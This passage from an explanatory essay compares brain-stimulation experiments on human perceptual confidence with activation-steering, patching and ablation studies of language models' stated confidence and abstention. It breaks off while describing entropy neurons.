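Di Luzio, Tarasi and colleagues (2022), in *Human perceptual and metacognitive decision-making rely on distinct brain networks*, stimulated pathways that carry signals back to the early visual cortex. A connection between two neurons tends to strengthen when the first repeatedly fires just before the second. The researchers tried to use this effect by delivering 90 pairs of magnetic pulses over 15 minutes, with the second pulse of each pair over the early visual cortex.

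One group of 17 people received the first pulse over V5, the motion-sensitive area also known as hMT, 20 milliseconds before the second. Another 17 received the first pulse over the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal cortex, 30 milliseconds before the second. A control group of 17 received the parietal and visual pulses simultaneously, which should not strengthen the connection.

Everyone judged whether dots drifted left or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They did 600 trials before stimulation, 600 immediately after it and 600 half an hour later. The share of dots that moved together varied from 0% to 80%. The motion threshold is the share a person needs to be right 75% of the time, so a lower threshold means better motion sensitivity. The researchers measured efficiency as meta-d′ minus d′ at the difficulty levels closest to each person's threshold.

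The table gives the average changes after stimulation, with standardised effect sizes.

| Pathway | Change in threshold, in percentage points | Effect size | Change in meta-d′ − d′ | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V5 to early visual cortex | −1.85 (P = 0.02) | −0.77 | −0.02 (P = 0.89) | −0.03 |
| Parietal to early visual cortex | +0.88 (P = 0.28) | 0.38 | +0.46 (P = 0.01) | 0.79 |
| Control, simultaneous pulses | −0.01 (P = 0.97) | −0.01 | +0.02 (P = 1) | 0.04 |

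Strengthening the V5 pathway improved motion sensitivity, and strengthening the parietal pathway improved efficiency. Di Luzio and colleagues compared the two groups directly and found differences in both threshold (P = 0.001) and efficiency (P = 0.03), so the data show a double dissociation.

This double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single dissociation, which can arise because one test is less sensitive than the other. For example, stimulation might weaken a resource that both accuracy and confidence depend on, but the accuracy measure might be too coarse to reveal the loss. In Di Luzio and colleagues' experiment, each measure detected a change in one group, so neither was simply too coarse.

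A double dissociation is also hard to explain with a single resource. Suppose both motion sensitivity and efficiency improve as the resource increases, and both kinds of stimulation increase it from the same starting level. The kind that increases it more should then improve everything the other one improves, but neither kind did. A general effect such as alertness is an unlikely explanation for the same reason.

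Even so, the two processes could be successive steps in one chain rather than separate systems. One intervention would reduce noise before the choice, and the other would reduce noise between the choice and the confidence rating. Di Luzio and colleagues similarly suggest that strengthening the parietal pathway reduces noise in the confidence signal.

The evidence that V5 stimulation left efficiency unchanged is stronger than the evidence that parietal stimulation left the threshold unchanged. After V5 stimulation, the 95% interval for the change in efficiency runs from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of 0.3, which excludes an improvement as large as the parietal group's. After parietal stimulation, the interval for the change in threshold runs from an improvement of 0.3 points to a worsening of 2.1, which excludes the V5 group's improvement but allows a substantial loss of sensitivity. The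 Bayes factor for a change in the parietal group's threshold is inconclusive (0.69). The overall difference in efficiency among the three groups was only just significant (P = 0.046).

V5 stimulation improved motion sensitivity, but it also raised mean confidence on both correct answers (P = 0.01) and errors (P = 0.02). The double dissociation is therefore between motion sensitivity and metacognitive efficiency rather than mean confidence.

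A stronger signal alone would not explain this, because in signal detection theory it makes errors slightly less confident. But if signal and noise both grew, and the signal grew more, sensitivity and confidence on errors would both rise. Looser confidence criteria are another possibility.

Results from other experiments on the parietal cortex are mixed. Martin and colleagues applied theta-burst stimulation to it on both sides and found no change in efficiency for real or illusory shapes. Their site and method differed from Di Luzio and colleagues', so this is not a failed replication. *Targeted Neuromodulation of Perceptual Decision-Making Networks Causally Dissociates Sensory and Metacognitive performance*, a follow-up to the paired-pulse work, reports that strengthening the V5 pathway again changed both motion discrimination and average confidence. Theta-burst stimulation of the intraparietal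 sulcus then changed metacognitive performance but not motion discrimination.

Tarasi, Pasini and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, gave 88 people a cue that showed how likely a faint target was to appear. People were more confident when their answer agreed with the cue. Theta-burst stimulation of the right parietal cortex weakened this influence more than sham stimulation did. The researchers' index of the influence fell from 1.56 to 1.16 after theta-burst stimulation and from 1.60 to 1.44 after sham. d′, meta-d′ and mean confidence did not change detectably. Stimulating an area can therefore affect how people arrive at a confidence rating without detectably changing any of these three usual summary measures.

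### A pulse after the answer

An experimenter can avoid the uncertainty about accuracy by stimulating the brain after the person has answered. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) did this with single magnetic pulses over the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Each side mainly prepares movements of the opposite hand.

In one task, 17 people judged which of two noisy patches contained stripes. In another, 18 people judged whether a single patch of stripes was horizontal or vertical. They used the left hand for one answer and the right hand for the other, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each person received pulses on only one side of the head, either 100 milliseconds after the stripes appeared or immediately after the key press.

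When a person had answered with the right hand, a pulse over the right side of the brain, which controls the left hand, disturbed the area for the answer they had not chosen. Fleming and colleagues report that such pulses lowered confidence in correct answers compared with pulses over the area for the chosen hand. One possible reason is that the pulse strengthened the neural evidence for the rejected answer. Another is that it added noise to the confidence signal, which would lower ratings on correct answers and raise them on errors.

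The coefficients they published imply the following differences in rating points between pulses over the unchosen and chosen hands' areas.

| Task | Time of pulse | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patch | Before the answer | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| Which patch | After the answer | −0.04 | +0.11 |
| Which orientation | Before the answer | −0.19 | +0.13 |
| Which orientation | After the answer | −0.21 | −0.05 |

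Confidence on correct answers fell substantially only in the orientation task. In the patch task, most of the change was a rise in confidence on errors. In both tasks, confidence separated correct answers from errors less well when the pulse was over the unchosen hand's area (P = 0.01 in each).

Because each person received pulses on only one side, comparing the chosen and unchosen hands also compares left-hand and right-hand answers. The numbers of people stimulated on the left and right were unequal, so a habit of feeling surer about answers from one hand could distort the results. But the imbalance was in opposite directions in the two tasks, and the effect on how well confidence separated correct answers from errors did not reverse. Another 17 people did the patch task with pulses over the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly, and their confidence did not change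 significantly, so a simple disturbance of the hands is an unlikely explanation.

Accuracy did not change significantly in either task. However, for pulses before the answer in the patch task, the 95% interval includes differences of up to six or seven percentage points in either direction. Pulses after the answer cannot change its accuracy, because the computer has already recorded the key press. Likewise, steering a language model after it has answered cannot change the accuracy of that answer.

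Because the pulse arrives after the choice, it cannot change accuracy. If it changes confidence, then confidence depends on something that happens between the answer and the rating. This could be further accumulation of evidence, the readout of a confidence signal or the choice of a number for the rating. The result does not rule out that the disturbed activity also contributes to the choice.

Across both tasks, pulses over the unchosen hand's area lowered meta-d′/d′ (P = 0.02). The drop was significant for pulses before the answer (P = 0.004) but not for pulses after it (P = 0.35), although the effects at the two times did not differ significantly (P = 0.15). Rahnev cites later studies that question whether people rating their confidence routinely use information that arrives after a choice.

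## Steering a language model's stated confidence after it has answered

A magnetic pulse delivered after a person presses a key to answer can change their confidence rating but not the answer. Kumaran and colleagues created the same situation in a language model by putting a finished answer into the prompt, asking the model how likely it was to be correct, and altering the model's activations as it processed the prompt. They wanted to know when the model works out its confidence, and whether the rating reflects more than the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Most of their experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers.

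### Cached or on-demand confidence

Gemma first answered each question. A new prompt then showed the question, Gemma's answer, a newline, and instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and Gemma's next token gave the rating. Gemma got 77% of 7,858 questions right, and its ratings had a type-2 ROC area of 0.71.

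The most important tokens are the newline after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces its rating. In a transformer, each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, so activity at the newline can depend on the whole answer but not on the instructions that follow.

Under the on-demand hypothesis, which Kumaran and colleagues call "just-in-time", the model computes its confidence from the question and answer only when it reaches the final colon. Under the cached hypothesis, it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result at the newline and retrieves it later. Both hypotheses predict that steering at the final colon will change the rating. Only the cached hypothesis predicts that steering at the newline will also change it, and will do so in earlier layers than steering at the colon.

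Kumaran and colleagues argue that activity at the newline is the same as if Gemma had just written the answer itself, but that would require all the earlier text to be the same, and it was different. The prompt that produced the answers began with the confidence instructions, whereas the rating prompt began by introducing a question and an answer that the model had given before. That opening might itself lead the model to evaluate the answer. The experiments can therefore show that Gemma computes something like confidence before it is asked for a rating, but not that it does so whenever it answers a question.

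### Steering in both directions

The researchers made a steering vector from 25 trials that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", subtracting the average activity on the low-confidence trials from the average on the high-confidence ones. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector could not simply encode whether an answer was right. They scaled the vector to 6% or 15% of the size of the residual stream, then added or subtracted it at one token and one layer while Gemma rated 200 other answers.

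Adding the vector at the newline raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but mostly in layers 30 to 35, as the cached hypothesis predicts. Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline, at an earlier colon in the instructions or at the first token of the answer. It did work at the last token of the answer, but a change there might alter the answer the model is rating.

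A large enough change to a model's activations can have odd effects simply because the activations become abnormal. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this by comparing steered with unsteered activity, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They conclude that steering stayed within the natural range, but their figures support this only for the weaker setting. At the newline, activity from different trials usually had a similarity of at least 0.998. Weak steering left a similarity of 0.999, but strong steering reduced it to between 0.992 and 0.994. Strong steering at the control token distorted the activity just as much without changing the rating, which is better evidence against a general disturbance.

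### Patching, ablation and swaps

Steering shows that activity at the newline can change the rating. To measure how much of the normal rating this activity can support, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. They first replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which reduced 200 high-confidence ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activity at a single token and layer.

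Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, or roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered almost all of the lost confidence, which is unsurprising because the model reads the rating directly from there.

Restoring the newline might bring back information about the answer, which later layers could use to work out confidence from scratch. In the swap experiment, the researchers tested this by replacing the newline activity on one trial with activity from another trial whose question and answer had similar lengths. If the newline carried only the content of an answer, activity from any other trial should be equally disruptive, whatever that trial's confidence.

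Replacing the activity at the newline with activity from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating on a high-confidence trial, and the reverse swap raised it. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between trials with similar confidence, and they peaked at layer 26. Swaps at the token after the newline had no such effect. The activity at the newline therefore carries information that is linked to confidence and transfers between questions. That information could still be a sign that the fact is well known, which later layers turn into a high rating.

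Ablating the newline partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, patching and swaps at the newline changed the ratings, but ablation had no effect. Information about confidence was also present throughout the written reasoning, so the model could probably get it from there instead.

### Blocking the routes to the rating

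A language model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention. Kumaran and colleagues blocked chosen connections between tokens and counted how often the rating changed. As a control, they blocked attention from the final colon to the token after the newline, which changed about 10% of ratings.

| Connection blocked in the full prompt | Ratings that changed |
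|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| All later tokens reading the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the newline could still read it | 20% |
| All later tokens reading any answer token | 70% |
| The same, but the newline could still read them | 40% |

Blocking the direct connection from the newline to the final colon had no effect in this prompt, probably because more than a hundred tokens of instructions between them could pass the information on. The researchers therefore tried a much shorter prompt, to which the model responded with a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the same connection now changed about 21% of ratings, mainly when it was blocked in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the connection from the answer to the newline changed about 20%, when it was blocked in layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers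 suggests that information flows from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

These results count against the model computing its confidence only at the final colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that they rule out on-demand computation, but in the full prompt, 80% of ratings stayed the same when no later token could attend to the newline, so the model can usually produce its rating by another route. It could evaluate the answer at the instruction tokens, after the request for a rating has begun. The researchers call cached retrieval the dominant route and accept that there may be others. Their experiments show that the cached route exists, but are weaker evidence that it is dominant.

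### More than the probability of the answer

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model's stated confidence simply reflects the probability it assigned to its answer. They summarised the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the minimum and the value for the first token. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

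They also intervened at the colon just before the answer, the token whose activity produces the answer's first word. Steering, patching and ablation there did not change the rating. A linear probe (a simple formula fitted to predict something from activations) explained about 20% of the variance in confidence from this token, compared with about 75% from the newline for a probe fitted with the same settings.

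The researchers take this as support for a second-order account, in which the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. If the confidence rating only reported the signal that produced the answer, it should closely follow the answer's probability, and interventions at the token that produces the answer should change the rating.

This argument works against a narrow first-order account, in which the signal is the probability of the exact words. That probability is a poor measure of the evidence because it also depends on phrasing. The evidence also doesn't all have to pass through the colon before the answer. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gathered facts about a subject at the subject's tokens in the question. The model can also access those tokens when it processes the newline, so the same stored knowledge could determine both the answer and the rating.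 The 38% figure also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the newline worked best, so some of what the probe found there may not affect the rating.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers but 68% of its wrong ones. They argue that a first-order system could not reject any of its answers, because it always chooses the answer in which it has the most confidence.

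That is true of a choice between two options, where the preferred one must have at least a 50% chance, but not of open questions. A model might give its best answer a 30% chance and every other answer less. It could then correctly judge, without any second signal, that its best answer is probably wrong.

Among Gemma's wrong answers, the confidence it had stated earlier predicted which ones it would reject (ROC area 0.74, where 0.5 is chance), but token probabilities did not (0.48). For the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe of its activity at the newline gave some indication of whether the new answer would be right (0.61). Stated confidence and the other outward signals did no better than chance.

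The newline therefore carries information beyond the answer's probability, but that information may not be about correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models for an answer and a confidence rating, and later let them keep the answer or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an area under the ROC curve that was 0.16 higher on average.

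Some gap is expected, because the choice might depend directly on confidence while correctness also depends on facts the model lacks. So for four models that did not write out their reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice (median area 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If answer probability captures most of the information these models have about their own correctness, the rest of their stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit to the answer.

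In Gemma 4, activity at the newline predicted the later choice with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an area of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Steering along the part of the confidence direction unrelated to answer probability also changed how often the model withdrew its answer. A signal that changes readiness to commit without tracking correctness resembles a confidence criterion in signal detection theory, so steering may affect models the way a shift in criteria would affect people.

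### Mean confidence or metacognitive sensitivity?

The answer is already in the prompt when researchers steer the model's confidence, so the steering cannot change accuracy. These experiments therefore cannot show whether the model's confidence is separate from the processing that produces its answers. Researchers can test that only by intervening before the model answers, as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026).

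The experiments could still show which aspect of confidence an intervention changes. Steering clearly changed mean confidence, but Kumaran and colleagues give the ROC area only for unsteered ratings, so they do not report whether steering also changed metacognitive sensitivity. Adding the same vector on every trial might just raise all the ratings, like Ben's extra ten points. But the scale ends at "Almost certain", so strong steering would also push many answers into the top class and make the ratings less informative.

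This would be easy to check. The margin of error for the area would be about ±0.08 with 200 questions and about ±0.01 with all 7,858. The same check would be useful for ablation, which should reduce sensitivity because it removes information specific to each answer.

The error-detection experiments come closer to measuring metacognitive sensitivity. Kumaran and colleagues calculated a form of it, a d′ for how well Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts separated its correct answers from its errors. Corrupting the answer reduced this d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline's activity at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, which recovered 74% of the loss. Activity at the newline can therefore support most of the model's ability to tell its correct answers from its errors.

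Ablating the newline alone, however, never changed d′ by more than about 0.06. The last token of the answer seems to carry the same information. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 after ablating only that last token and 0.31 after ablating both it and the newline. An experimenter who ablated only the newline would have wrongly concluded that it plays no part in detecting errors.

An independent experiment by Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), reported in *Wired for Overconfidence*, gives indirect evidence that steering can reduce sensitivity. They looked for the components that inflate stated confidence in two models with about three billion parameters each. Each model again rated an answer that was already fixed. They steered ten components in each model away from high confidence, then measured calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the Brier score,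 which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate correct answers from errors.

| Steering strength, Llama-3.2-3B | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

Moderate steering made the model much less overconfident. But when the strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, calibration improved while the Brier score got worse, so the ratings must have become less able to separate correct answers from errors. Steering that seems only to correct mean confidence can also remove useful information, and a calibration score alone would not show this.

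### Stated confidence and the signal for correctness

A model whose stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness might still hold a better estimate elsewhere. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such an estimate in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) had found a single direction for how uncertain a model's answers sound. Miao and Ungar compared the direction for stated confidence with one for accuracy.

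They measured accuracy as the share of 50 attempts at a question that were correct, and trained a probe to predict it from the model's activity just before it answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate its chance of solving a problem without solving it. The probe direction for these ratings was nearly perpendicular to the first, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer, which is about as close to perpendicular as two random directions in a space of that size would typically be.

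Perpendicular directions can still carry related information, because activity along them may rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar therefore removed ten directions that predicted accuracy and tried to predict stated confidence from what was left. The new probe had 96% to 99% of the original probe's predictive power. When they instead removed ten directions that predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The two signals seem largely separate, though they overlap in some layers.

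Unlike the ratings that Kumaran and colleagues studied, these are made before the model attempts the problem. It has no answer to evaluate yet, so the result does not show what the newline after an answer contains. *Wired for Overconfidence* offers some evidence about confidence in an answer the model has already given. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a model's wrong answer with the right one, its preference for high confidence ratings fell by 8.5 units on their scale. It fell by 7.7 when they substituted another plausible but wrong answer. The components they found seem to favour the model's own answer, whether or not it is right. But they selected only questions on which the right answer sharply lowered confidence, so the result may not apply to the model's ratings in general.

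Miao and Ungar also steered stated confidence. They made their vector by having the model rate its confidence on the same questions under 11 different instructions, some of which told it to assume it was probably wrong. Comparing ratings of the same question removes differences in difficulty, but it also means the vector may largely represent how modest the model was instructed to be. On mathematics problems, steering moved Llama-3.1-8B's average rating from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

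They then chose a steering strength for each question so that the rating would match the accuracy probe's estimate. In Mistral-7B, this reduced calibration error from 35 to 3 percentage points. The improvement shows that the probe's estimate was useful and that steering can make the model state it. Because the experimenters read out the estimate and chose the steering strength themselves, the result does not show that the model would use the estimate without help.

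Miao and Ungar also tried a prompt that asked for a confidence rating and a solution together, so that steering could affect accuracy. They report, without giving figures, that accuracy fell more the more they steered stated confidence. They link this to a conflict between the two tasks, because the directions for confidence and accuracy partly opposed each other under the joint prompt. Their cosine similarity was as low as −0.63, compared with as high as +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt. But the steering could also have lowered accuracy by disrupting the model generally. In their main experiments, they used steering vectors of up to 75% of the typical size of the activations, five times the relative strength of the strongest steering described above for Gemma.

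## Steering a language model's confidence before it answers

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran's group steered Gemma 3 27B before it answered, when steering could still change the answer. They recorded whether Gemma answered each question or abstained, rather than asking it for a rating. Steering changed the abstention rate by almost 60 percentage points, while accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell by about five points. Accuracy may have fallen because steering altered some of Gemma's answers, or only because Gemma attempted harder questions.

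### A vector built from answer margins

The researchers gave Gemma factual questions, each with four possible answers numbered 1 to 4. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, and told Gemma to choose 5 if none seemed clearly correct. Every question actually had a correct answer. The researchers rescaled the probabilities Gemma assigned to the five digits to match its accuracy more closely, then used them as its confidence in each option. Gemma always gave the most probable digit, so it abstained whenever 5 was more probable than any of the four answers.

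For each question, the researchers calculated a margin:

m = confidence in the best answer − confidence in abstaining

They then took 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. In the large-margin group, confidence averaged 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the small-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had come close to abstaining. The vector was the difference between the two groups' average activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Each group contained similar numbers of the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, to keep the vector from favouring a particular digit.

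Like the stated-confidence vector, this vector cannot simply separate right answers from wrong ones, but it may separate well-known facts from lucky guesses, since an answer with a confidence of 0.29 is often little better than a guess. It could therefore represent the strength of the evidence for an answer, which also helps determine which answer Gemma chooses.

### Harder questions or altered answers?

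The researchers added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 other questions. At its strongest, the vector was 6% of the size of the residual stream, the same as the weaker setting in the experiments on stated confidence. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The effect of steering peaked at layer 31. The table gives averages over layers 30 to 40, and its counts were calculated from the percentages.

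| | Strongest downward steering | Strongest upward steering |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Questions answered | 168 | 465 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Correct answers | 99 | 250 |

Suppose that Gemma gave the same answers to the first 168 questions in both conditions. The accuracy of the answers that upward steering added would then be

(250 − 99) / (465 − 168) ≈ 51%.

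Steering may have changed none of Gemma's answers, and accuracy may have fallen because Gemma attempted questions it was less able to answer. But if the added questions were no harder than the first 168, Gemma should have got 59.2% of all 465 right, or about 275. It got 250, so steering would have reduced the number of correct answers by a net 25. Any mixture of the two explanations would also fit the results.

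Gemma's unsteered performance roughly indicates how much of the fall to expect from harder questions alone. When it had to choose one of four answers, it got 55.1% of 1,000 questions right. When it could abstain, it answered 41.6% correctly and 31.2% wrongly, and abstained on 27.2%. (The supplement puts accuracy on the answered questions at 60.5%, but these figures give 57.1%.) If the option to abstain only made Gemma withhold some of its answers, it still gave 41.6/55.1 = 75.5% of its right answers and 31.2/44.9 = 69.5% of its wrong ones. Treating these two rates as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of only 0.18, so abstaining did little to screen out errors.

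If steering moved only the criterion for answering and left this d′ unchanged, signal detection theory predicts that Gemma's accuracy would be 60% when it answers 33.5% of the questions and 56% when it answers 93%. The measured accuracies, 59.2% and 53.7%, match these predictions well within the margins of error of about seven and five percentage points. A shift in criterion could therefore explain most of the fall in accuracy.

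That doesn't show that Gemma's answers stayed the same, because steering could make some wrong answers right and a similar number of right answers wrong. Even without steering, the most probable of the four answers changed on about a quarter of the questions when the researchers added the option to abstain and the warning that came with it.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, met the same problem when they steered models to reduce stereotyping. On 1,500 questions that gave enough information for a definite answer but also offered an "unknown" option, steering switched 20.8% of the responses to "unknown". The remaining answers seemed to show more stereotyping than before. When Li and colleagues reweighted these answers to match the mix of question types that the model had answered without steering, more than half of the apparent increase disappeared. In Llama-3.2-3B,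 however, similar steering changed the answers while hardly affecting how often the model chose "unknown". A vector can therefore change which questions a model answers or what it answers, depending on the model.

### Forced choices under steering

To settle the question for Gemma, researchers would need its preferred answer to all 500 questions at every steering strength, including those on which it abstained. They could keep the prompt and record which of the first four options has the highest probability. This would be better than removing option 5 and steering Gemma while it chooses among the other four, because changing the prompt can change the answers.

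The paper and its supplement report Gemma's forced-choice accuracy only without steering. The steered runs must have produced the probabilities needed to calculate accuracy with steering, because the researchers used the highest of the four answer probabilities in their later analysis. They also compared Gemma's preferences among the four answers with and without the option to abstain, and could make the same comparison with and without steering.

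If steering hardly changed Gemma's preferred answers, it would have affected the model's tendency to answer but not which answers it chose. Many changed answers would mean that steering had affected the processing that produces them, even if overall accuracy stayed the same. *Causal Evidence* ran Gemma with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, so random sampling could not have caused any of the changes.

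A reliable estimate of the net effect on accuracy would require more questions. Suppose steering changed 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. The margin of error for the net change would be about three percentage points with 500 questions, and about one point with all of the roughly 4,000 questions in SimpleQA, the collection the researchers drew on.

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports that steering models before they began to write out their reasoning changed their answers in more than half of cases. But the steering vectors came from probes trained to predict the answer, so they were much more likely to change it than a vector that contrasts large and small margins.

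### What the mediation analysis adds

The researchers also asked whether steering changed Gemma's confidence or the rule for turning that confidence into a decision to abstain. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an intervention's effect among possible intermediate steps.

They measured the change in confidence as the change in the margin m. They measured the change in the decision rule as the difference between two fitted curves, one with steering and one without, that relate confidence in the best answer to the probability of abstaining. The change in margin accounted for 67.1% of the effect on abstention, and the change in the decision rule accounted for 26.2%. Controlling for question difficulty raised the first figure to 71.0%.

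Together with the remaining direct effect, which was about 39% of the total, these percentages add up to more than 130%. This can happen in a logistic regression, and the researchers warn that the parts need not add up to 100%.

The analysis assumes that no unmeasured factor confounds the relationship between steering and abstention, and that steering changes confidence, which then changes abstention. The first assumption is reasonable for steering because the experimenters controlled it, but other factors could affect both the margin and the decision to abstain.

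The assumption about order is harder to defend, because the confidence measure and the decision come from the same five probabilities at the same token. Gemma abstains exactly when its margin m is below zero, so its margin without steering plus the change in margin determines whether it abstains. It is therefore unsurprising that the change in margin accounted for much of the effect.

The change in margin also doesn't show which of Gemma's preferences moved. Confidence in the best answer rose as confidence in abstaining fell (r = −0.89), which the researchers interpret as a coordinated shift. But the five probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering one raises the total of the others. The next table shows two ways of raising the margin from 0.12 to 0.34, starting from Gemma's average unsteered confidence in its best answer and in abstaining.

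| | Best answer | Other three answers | Abstaining | Best answer's share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 49% |
| Lower score for abstaining | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 49% |
| Higher score for the best answer | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 65% |

In the second row, Gemma has only become less inclined to abstain, and the evidence for each answer relative to the others is unchanged. In the third row, the evidence for the best answer has become stronger. The mediation analysis gives both rows the same confidence shift. They differ in the last column, which researchers could calculate from the same probabilities as the forced choices.

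### Metacognitive estimate or decision variable?

The margin resembles a comparison in signal detection theory between the strength of the evidence and a confidence criterion. Confidence in the best answer corresponds to the evidence, and confidence in abstaining corresponds to the criterion. The two groups of questions used to build the vector differed by 0.35 in confidence in the best answer and by 0.15 in confidence in abstaining. The vector therefore probably mixes both kinds of confidence, and its construction doesn't isolate a separate estimate of correctness.

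There is good evidence that differences between a model's answer scores can act as a decision variable, the quantity that determines the choice. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), using simple visual judgements such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. Qwen 2.5 7B was more likely to be right when the gap between the two answers' scores was larger, even among equally difficult images. As the images became easier, the gap grew on correct answers and shrank on errors. Signal detection theory predicts this because errors on easy images occur only when noise pushes the evidence just past the choice criterion. The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning, so it may not hold for every kind of question.

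In the abstention experiment, the margin compares an answer with abstaining instead of with another answer. But Gemma also strongly preferred a single answer on the large-margin questions, so the vector could still change the decision variable. *Causal Evidence* describes confidence based on answer probabilities as the closest available proxy for a first-order signal. A vector built from that measure is therefore an odd choice for isolating what Fleming and Daw call second-order confidence.

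Gemma's activity at the token where the researchers steered it contains information beyond the answer probabilities. In a version of the task without the option to abstain, this activity explained 58% of the variance in confidence based on those probabilities and 39% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. It also predicted whether Gemma would later abstain on the same question, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence. It was worse at predicting whether the answer was correct, with an area of 0.59. The extra information seems to be more about Gemma's readiness to answer than its chance of being right.

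In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice test with an option to abstain. They found that role-playing prompts mainly changed a model's willingness to answer, not its knowledge, and they traced the change to about 0.5% of the model's neurons.

Researchers could try to separate the two signals by building one vector from answer probabilities and another from stated confidence, then removing what they share. Kumaran found this impractical in Gemma 3, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 32, close to the layer where steering had the most effect on abstention. In Gemma 4, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.48 in the relevant layers, low enough to separate them. The distinct part of each vector changed how often Gemma 4 withdrew its answer.

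Steering with the same two parts before Gemma 4 answers would be a more direct test. If the part specific to answer probabilities changed the model's preferred answers, while the part specific to stated confidence changed only how often it abstained, the two signals would affect the choice differently. If both parts changed the preferred answers, the stated-confidence signal would not be separate from the processing that produces those answers.

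It would also help to ask the steered model for a confidence rating, because the margin vector might make Gemma more willing to answer without making it rate its answers as more likely to be correct. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related result. Vectors built from confidence changed the probability that a model would go back on an answer it had just proposed, but vectors built from the model's commitment to its proposed answer did not effectively change its stated confidence.

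## Neurons that change a model's certainty but not its preferred word

Kumaran's group did not report whether steering Gemma's willingness to answer also changed the answers it preferred. The answer is clearer for entropy neurons, a small group in the last layer of many language models. They make the model more or less certain of the next word but rarely change which word it ranks first. Researchers can trace this effect step by step, which nobody can yet do for an intervention on a human brain. But because the model's arithmetic nearly guarantees that the top-ranked word stays the same, these neurons are weak evidence for a separate confidence process.

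Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next words. It is zero when one word has all the probability, and highest when every word is equally likely. (Models actually predict tokens, but whole words make the examples simpler.)

### From the neuron to the word scores

Each neuron in the last layer adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream. Two groups had noticed that some of these vectors in GPT-2 were unusually long but seemed to do almost nothing to the word scores. This was odd, because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk any that served no purpose. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out what the vectors do:

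1. The neuron adds its vector to the stream. In GPT-2 Small, the stream holds 768 numbers, which a final matrix converts into scores for 50,257 tokens. About a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on the scores, and the entropy neurons' vectors lie almost entirely in those directions.
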